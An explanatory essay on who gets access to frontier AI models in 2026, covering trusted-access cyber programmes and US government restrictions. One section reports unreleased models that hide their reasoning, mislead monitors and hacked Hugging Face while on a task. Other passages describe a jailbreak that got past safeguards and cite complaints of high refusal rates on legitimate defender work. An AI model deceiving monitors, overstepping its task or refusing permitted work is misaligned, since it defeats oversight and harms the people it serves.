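# Access to Frontier AI Models and Public Participation in Assessing Their Risks

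## What do access, responsibility and participation mean here?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models. Each company decides who may use its models and in what form, unless a government overrules it. Everyone else either uses the models on those terms or goes without, and can be affected by how others use them. This raises questions of access (who gets to use a frontier model), responsibility (who has to reduce the risks it creates) and participation (who has a say in judging those risks).

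The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it (EU law calls it the provider). A deployer uses the model in its own work or services, as a hospital or a bank might. Users type questions and read the answers. Affected people are those whose lives are changed by the use of a model, whether or not they use it themselves. For example, a bank employee might run a loan applicant's file through a model, and the applicant may not know that the model exists. One organisation can hold several roles. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it is both developer and deployer.

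### Forms of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. According to Solaiman, closed release concentrates power in the company that holds the model, but open release makes risks harder to control. Five forms of release matter most for frontier models in 2026, and a single model can take several at once.

Some models are available only inside the company that made them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders can't use such models and can only read what the company chooses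 to publish, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased Claude.

Under trusted access, the developer gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it offered the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Mythos 5 came without the safeguards against cyberattacks, where safeguards are measures that block or limit what a released model will do. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in either field could apply for Mythos 5.2. The developer can end trusted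 access for one organisation without affecting anyone else's.

An API is an interface that lets other software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. A customer with a programmer can build a product on it, and some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells programmers that the public model can decline requests sent through the API, and that their software should be able to retry them on another Claude model.

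A chat product can be used without programming. The user types into a website or phone application and reads the reply, but has no control over how the request is handled in between. Fable 5 included classifiers, separate AI systems that screened requests and passed those about cyberattacks, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests too, though it put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. The developer can also change the terms of access. Anthropic announced at launch that ordinary subscriptions would include Fable 5 only until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay extra until the company had more computing capacity.

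With trusted access, an API or a chat product, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this "structured access", Toby Shevlane's term for supplying capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can revoke access quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order, one that restricts supplying a technology to foreigners, at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. The order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day. Its less powerful models stayed available, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company later restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

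None of this works once a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it on suitable hardware. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, users can study such a model, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own machines, but they can also remove its safeguards. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but the developer cannot take the file back from people who already have it, and nobody can make them replace it with a version that repairs its flaws.

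Having a model's file is not enough to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware costs for two large open-weight models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. The chips for DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $256,000. Some much smaller models run on a personal computer, but they often perform worse. The paper therefore separates release, which makes a model available, from access, which also requires money and hardware, usable software, and a model that works in the user's language.

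### The stages of a risk assessment

Assessors first identify the harms a model might cause. Some developers use threat modelling, which traces step by step how misuse of the model could harm someone. Bengio and colleagues also list consultation with experts, users and affected communities. Assessors then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, using benchmarks (standard tests), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or trials in real settings. Someone then has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, someone has to choose mitigations, which are steps that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as adding a filter or narrowing the release. Monitoring after release shows whether the estimates were accurate, and the process starts again when new harms come to light.

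The judgement of acceptability differs from the others because more testing can narrow an estimate of risk but cannot settle how much risk is worth running, or for whose benefit. In practice the developer decides, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking that decision before a release.

The EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call on frontier developers to assess large-scale risks but give little detail on how to do so. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. The code of practice that accompanies the EU law calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and the field has no consensus on what they are.

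Part of the difficulty is technical. Engineers can assess a nuclear reactor by starting with a possible accident, working back through the combinations of failed components and human errors that could cause it, and estimating the probability of each. American regulators published a landmark study of this kind in 1975. The method depends on knowing in advance how a system can fail, and nobody can list all the ways a model could fail when people use it for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues consider only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. They leave out bias and job losses, although they think some of the methods may apply there too.

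### Where the three questions met

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was an early paper to bring access, responsibility and participation together. It catalogued 21 risks of language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, including unequal access to their benefits. To benefit from a model, people need an internet connection, a device, some skill and a language that the model handles well. Weidinger and colleagues classed unequal access as a harm already observed, whereas others on their list were only anticipated, and they described how it can reinforce itself. Companies can more easily build products for groups that the model serves reliably, so other groups get fewer good products and benefit less. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that almost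 every new technology spreads unevenly. But developers choose which languages to train a model in, so they are partly responsible for the unevenness.

Weidinger and colleagues also base their argument about responsibility on access. In 2021 only a few research groups and application builders could work with raw models. Training or adapting one took rare skills and a great deal of computing power, and products followed research so quickly that third parties had little time to anticipate problems. Since few others could examine the models, Weidinger and colleagues concluded that the duty to address the risks fell "significantly" on developers. This seems accurate for 2021, but it treats limited access as a given. Developers themselves decided who could examine their models, and they could have shared the work of assessment by giving more outside evaluators access.

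The paper recommends that future research bring more perspectives into the assessment. Benchmarks miss much of what happens when a particular institution adopts a tool, so Weidinger and colleagues wanted ethnographic work, in which researchers observe people in their own setting, and gave the example of a study of predictive policing tools in the New Delhi police force. They also argued that setting a clear and accountable threshold for "safe enough" takes input from a broad community. They acknowledged that this is difficult because people disagree about what counts as toxic speech, somebody has to decide whose views count for a given product, and thresholds may need revising as norms change. They cite a finding that some methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups, so the choice of mitigations also matters to affected people. Weidinger and colleagues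 worked within their own research circle and named engagement with outside perspectives as a next step.

According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require such practices by law.

### A clinic considers a chatbot

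A clinic in a low-income country might consider offering its patients a chatbot for questions about symptoms and medicines between visits. It cannot use a model that a company keeps for internal use, it is unlikely to get into a trusted access programme aimed at security teams and research laboratories, and it does not have a quarter of a million dollars for the chips to run a large open-weight model. It could still use a chat product, an API or a small open-weight model.

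The API may be cheaper than expected. Suppose patients hold 10,000 conversations a month, each with 2,000 tokens sent and 500 received. This would cost $360 a month with Fable 5.2. It would cost about $11 with DeepSeek v3 at its early-2025 price, which Solaiman and colleagues give as $0.27 per million tokens sent and $1.10 per million received. With either model, the clinic needs a working connection and depends on a company abroad. If it had built its service on Fable 5, it would have lost that model on 12 June for reasons unrelated to its patients. No one outside the clinic can switch off a small model on the clinic's own computer, and patients' questions stay in the building, but someone at the clinic has to install, test and maintain it.

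Responsibility is harder to determine. The developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing. The clinic, as deployer, knows its patients and decides whether a nurse reads the answers first. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. They also cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, which may well include these patients' language. If a patient comes to harm, the cause could lie in the training, the application, the clinic's procedures or how the patient phrased the question. The law divides duties between developer and deployer, but it can be difficult to trace a harm to one of them.

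A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the relevant knowledge is spread across different people. If 2% of the 10,000 conversations contain unsafe advice, and patients act on a quarter of it before a nurse notices, 50 patients a month follow unsafe advice. Testing can estimate the 2%, if somebody tests in the right language. The quarter depends on things that patients and nurses know and a developer on another continent mostly doesn't: how far people live from the clinic, what a second visit costs them and how much they trust a machine.

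So the clinic has a practical reason to ask patients, apart from any right they have to a say. It also needs their judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. People whose alternative is no advice at all might accept a chatbot that a city hospital would reject, or they might resent the suggestion that a lower standard is good enough for them. The clinic could run a survey, or it could give a group of patients information and time to deliberate before they judge. It would also have to consider people who never use the chatbot, such as a baby whose mother asks it about a fever. Participation at the clinic can influence only the clinic's own decisions. Patients can persuade it to put a nurse between them and the chatbot, but they can't change how the developer trains the model by taking part there.

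If the clinic gets no access, its patients lose any benefit the chatbot would have brought, and nobody there can find out how the model answers in their language or report its failures. People without access to a model can still be harmed by it. Criminals elsewhere can use AI systems to write scams aimed at the patients, and a model can do damage before its developer has released it to anyone. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, to unreleased models.

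## How do AI companies decide who gets their strongest models?

OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 by releasing GPT-2, a language model, in stages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it released only a version about a twelfth of that size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger and of stopping other researchers from checking its claims. The delay also had a limited effect, because two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy of the full model and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

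OpenAI staged that release by model size, and anyone could download the versions that were already out. Companies now mostly stage releases by user. Some people get a model months before others, or everyone gets it with safeguards on and a few vetted users get it with some of those safeguards turned off.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The programme began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

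On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them because a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large suppliers and large countries. An electricity company serving five million people falls far short of that figure, however badly its customers need it to have access. Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

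By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200. The company wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release. Later that month it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient.

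Mythos 5.2 starts at the same price as Fable 5.2, the safeguarded version of the same model, so approved customers pay nothing extra for looser safeguards. For many purposes the difference is tiny. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% on a set of scientific research tasks and Fable 74.6%, a gap that comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A payroll clerk would probably never notice the difference, but a malware analyst might find that Fable refuses the main part of the job.

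Anthropic also lets customers benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Since August, business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, have been able to have Mythos check their code. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack.

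### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then offered a single level of access to less powerful models. The expanded program has three new tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the highest tier. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An exploit is a working attack on a flaw.

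| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

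Applicants use an online portal to apply as an individual or an organisation. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one administrator applies for everyone in it. All applicants describe their security work.

Organisations then attest that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, staff must log in with more than a password, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the credentials that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December the login method must also resist phishing, in which a fake website steals a user's login details. Red Team Access already requires this, along with background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on every device.

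Red Team applicants also have to prove that they do this kind of work, though meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. An established testing firm can do so with a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw, or with a recognised accreditation. A company's in-house team has to document the company's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified staff, published work or a redacted test report.

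Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", even when the applicant is a foreign grid operator that wants to test its own network. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. The published rules do not specify whether the government can veto an applicant or only advise Anthropic.

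By default, Anthropic retains data from Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse, although some customers have exemptions. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants keep access to the public models and any lower tier they qualified for, and they can apply again after seven days.

Suppose an independent bug hunter pays for Claude's Pro plan and earns rewards by reporting flaws to companies. As an individual, the hunter can apply only for Defense Access and should hear back in about two days. Using Mythos would require buying credits on top of the Pro plan. Independent bug hunting counts as internal use, so the hunter needs no further approval. However, Defense Access is for confirming flaws, and hunters often need a working exploit to convince a company that a flaw is serious. Developing exploits falls under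 the Red Team tier. To apply for it, the hunter would have to set up a firm, either earn a credit in the firm's name or meet the conditions for small firms, and buy an API or enterprise account.

A security firm with two testers and no accreditation has a longer route. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. It also needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, so if either tester leaves, the firm no longer meets the conditions. While it waits for Red Team Access, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies. But approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test clients' systems, it must apply again to offer a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients see only the finished results. This second review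 takes about a week, so the firm would wait at least three weeks in total if Anthropic met its targets.

The small clinic from the previous section uses Claude's free plan, which excludes it from the programme. It could buy a paid plan, but Defense Access is meant for people who regularly do security work, and the clinic probably employs nobody who does. Approval would not help with its patients' questions, because the programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. The clinic's best hope is that whoever maintains its patient-record software has access to a strong model and uses it to find and repair flaws.

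### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started with more open access. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added higher levels of verification that unlocked more capable tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's rollout of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

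OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in place by May. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure had GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

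In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced attack-related requests in an internal test. The rate was 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue therefore makes almost no difference for the most sensitive work. It removes the outer filters that screen requests, which helps with tasks such as investigating an attack, but the model itself still refuses nearly all advanced attack-related requests.

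In November, just after Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants, OpenAI became more selective about access to its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and limited initial access to selected Daybreak Red customers, who by default have to connect from approved networks. Other Red customers were due to get it over the following weeks. OpenAI also uses trusted access in biology, for a model called GPT-Rosalind.

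Both companies rely on security firms to reach organisations that would never apply for access themselves. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. These firms can use OpenAI's cyber models on a customer's behalf, but the customer doesn't get access to the models, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, which lower the cost of access but don't replace vetting.

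Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to what Google calls high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. In July, Google restricted a small cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. In September, it released a general frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted defenders first. It also limited the first release of Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users.

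### Restrictions by country and owner

Even a basic subscription depends on where the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries and territories they serve, which leave out mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region it doesn't serve, wherever the company itself operates. A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Chinese parent cannot become a customer, even though Anthropic serves Singapore.

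Anthropic argued that the law in such places can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to develop competing ones. The ownership rule is easy to state, but it applies regardless of what a company does, so it excludes a Chinese-owned maker of hospital software in Malaysia along with a weapons manufacturer. Unlike the US government's order of June 2026, it does not depend on the nationality of individual users.

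### Models kept for staff

Trusted access is based on the assumption that the danger comes from the user. Mills reports a different problem with the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which sources described as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Checking customers' identities doesn't address this problem. In July, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face from the company's test environments while working on a task they had been given, with no outside customer involved.

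Keeping such a model inside the company reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but employees still use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Some employees doubted that executives would put safety ahead of profit, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

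If the companies reserved frontier models for their own staff, as some propose, outsiders could still get products built on them. This arrangement would extend Claude Security's approach to most uses of AI. Customers would receive a patch, a proof or a drug candidate, and the companies would decide which products to offer.

### Are the restrictions justified?

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to frontier models will become scarcer and more selective, partly because developers fear misuse and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers also lack computing power. Another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but serving another customer with an AI model uses chips that could serve someone else. Leicht expects the US government to add further restrictions. New models would go first to security agencies, then to trusted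 defenders, then to companies that pass strict checks, and only later to everyone else, often inside products that limit what the models can do.

Leicht argues that falling AI prices don't solve the problem, because the best model available stays expensive even as a given level of ability gets cheaper, and people competing with attackers or business rivals need the best. The release of Mythos followed Leicht's sequence fairly closely, but quickly. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to a safeguarded public version in roughly two months, and to individual applications in six.

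Of the three reasons, misuse best explains the cyber tiers. The same exploit can help a defender test a repair or help a criminal break in, so a developer has some reason to ask who wants it. But restricting access only delays attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. How much the delay helps depends on whether defenders use it to fix flaws. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck had already moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. Restriction also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were seeing frontier models refuse legitimate work at high rates.

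Preventing distillation is a weaker reason for these tiers. A company that wants to copy Claude's general abilities can collect answers from Fable, which it can buy without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Identity checks and the ownership rule are more relevant to preventing it, though such a company could try to buy through a front company.

Scarce computing power doesn't explain the split between Fable and Mythos either, because they are the same model at the same price. It also doesn't explain the limits of 75 and 25 users, which restrict how many people have access but not how much each person uses. It does help explain the usage limits. On Claude's more expensive individual plans, for example, Fable and Mythos together can use only half of the weekly allowance before the customer has to pay extra.

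Companies apply even well-justified restrictions at their own discretion. Critics object that they set tiers without publishing criteria or offering any way to appeal. The complaint about criteria was stronger in April, when Anthropic was choosing Glasswing's members itself. A small testing firm can now read almost exactly what evidence it needs for Red Team Access. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview*, OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours well-known firms, and an unsuccessful applicant would struggle to dispute OpenAI's judgement on it.

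Anthropic's criteria also leave room for judgement. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible grounds for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It also says that Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The later version omits this list. Companies have some reason to withhold details, because impostors could use a precise checklist to work out what to forge.

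That doesn't explain the lack of an appeal. A second reviewer could examine a refusal in confidence without publishing anything useful to impostors. Anthropic's rules don't mention such a reviewer, and the remedy they offer is to apply again to the same company. The companies could also publish how many applicants they accept and reject in each country, so that outsiders could see whether hospitals and utilities in poorer countries are getting in. When an organisation is turned down, its patients and customers bear part of the risk, but they have no role in the application.

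## How do governments open and close access?

Governments can override a company's rules on access. The US government did so twice in June 2026. It made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using and asked OpenAI to hold back one that was about to launch.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether an unreleased model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose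 the "trusted partners" who get it next.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the government gets access before even the companies in programmes like Project Glasswing. The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. AI developers' own programmes tend to miss organisations this small.

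Trump nearly signed a stricter version, which gave the government 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the signing event hours before it began, after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, and the final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final order.

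### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power, export control, to bar foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched that week. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The directive therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as to a customer in Toronto. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the engineer and cut off Americans abroad, whom the directive still allowed to use the models. An email address and a credit card don't show a customer's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched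 both models off for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

Businesses that had built products on the models had the same problem with their own staff and clients. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

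The government's stated concern was jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials feared that hostile groups could get past the safeguards in the same way. The administration also said that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

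Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over findings like this, no frontier developer could release new ones.

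Anthropic's tests suggest that the ban did little to stop anyone from repeating what Amazon had done, since an attacker could have used Kimi instead. The tests do less to address the wider worry about Fable's safeguards, which are all that keep its users from Mythos's hacking abilities. If somebody can get past them for a harmless task, someone else might be able to do so for a harmful one. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a small breach would reach only harmless material. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, but the government published no evidence against it.

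The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export control law a strained fit. For example, the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release of technology, and a user who can reach a model has only potential access to outputs it hasn't yet produced. The government could instead have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category for them.

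### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too, so access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Glasswing's foreign partners, some of which run power and water systems, were still waiting for access.

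Four days later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong.

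Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and give them computing power for their own tests and research. The government had no agreed scale for assessing jailbreaks in June, and Anthropic is drafting a common one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these.

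The government kept some say over who could use Mythos after the export controls ended. On the day they ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials to restore access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

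OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete attack on its own.

OpenAI gave about 20 organisations a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day Mythos partly returned. It shared the participants' names with the government. OpenAI wrote that cooperating was the quickest way to a wider release, but that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive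 Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

OpenAI said it had received approval from the government. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, July 2026).

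### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the arrangement is a de facto licensing system. He asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read the rules, and whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner argued in August, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government's steps together amounted to a licence, though no single step created one. The government wrote a voluntary process, then forced Anthropic's models off the market ten days later. Two weeks after that, another company agreed to a "request". Conner argues that no developer could treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries most about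 abuse. A president could secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or delay a company's model while a rival in which his family had invested went ahead.

Conner doesn't object to the power itself and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner proposes that Congress let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic similarly wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

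A developer can still legally ignore the framework. The executive order disclaims licensing, and as Just Security argued, the administration couldn't lawfully have required a permit without a statute. The delay to GPT-5.6 was also less than half the 30 days that the order allows. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of both companies' models. Anthropic's case, however, fell under export law and was not voluntary.

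Still, Conner's description fits what happened better than the White House's does. From 26 to 30 June, Anthropic needed an export licence to supply Mythos to any organisation that wasn't on Lutnick's list. OpenAI didn't need a licence, but it announced its wider release only after officials had finished testing. The system lacks the parts of licensing that protect applicants, such as published criteria, deadlines and appeals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing for roughly this reason. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, and argues that a government test for dangerous capability is the groundwork that a proper mandatory system would need.

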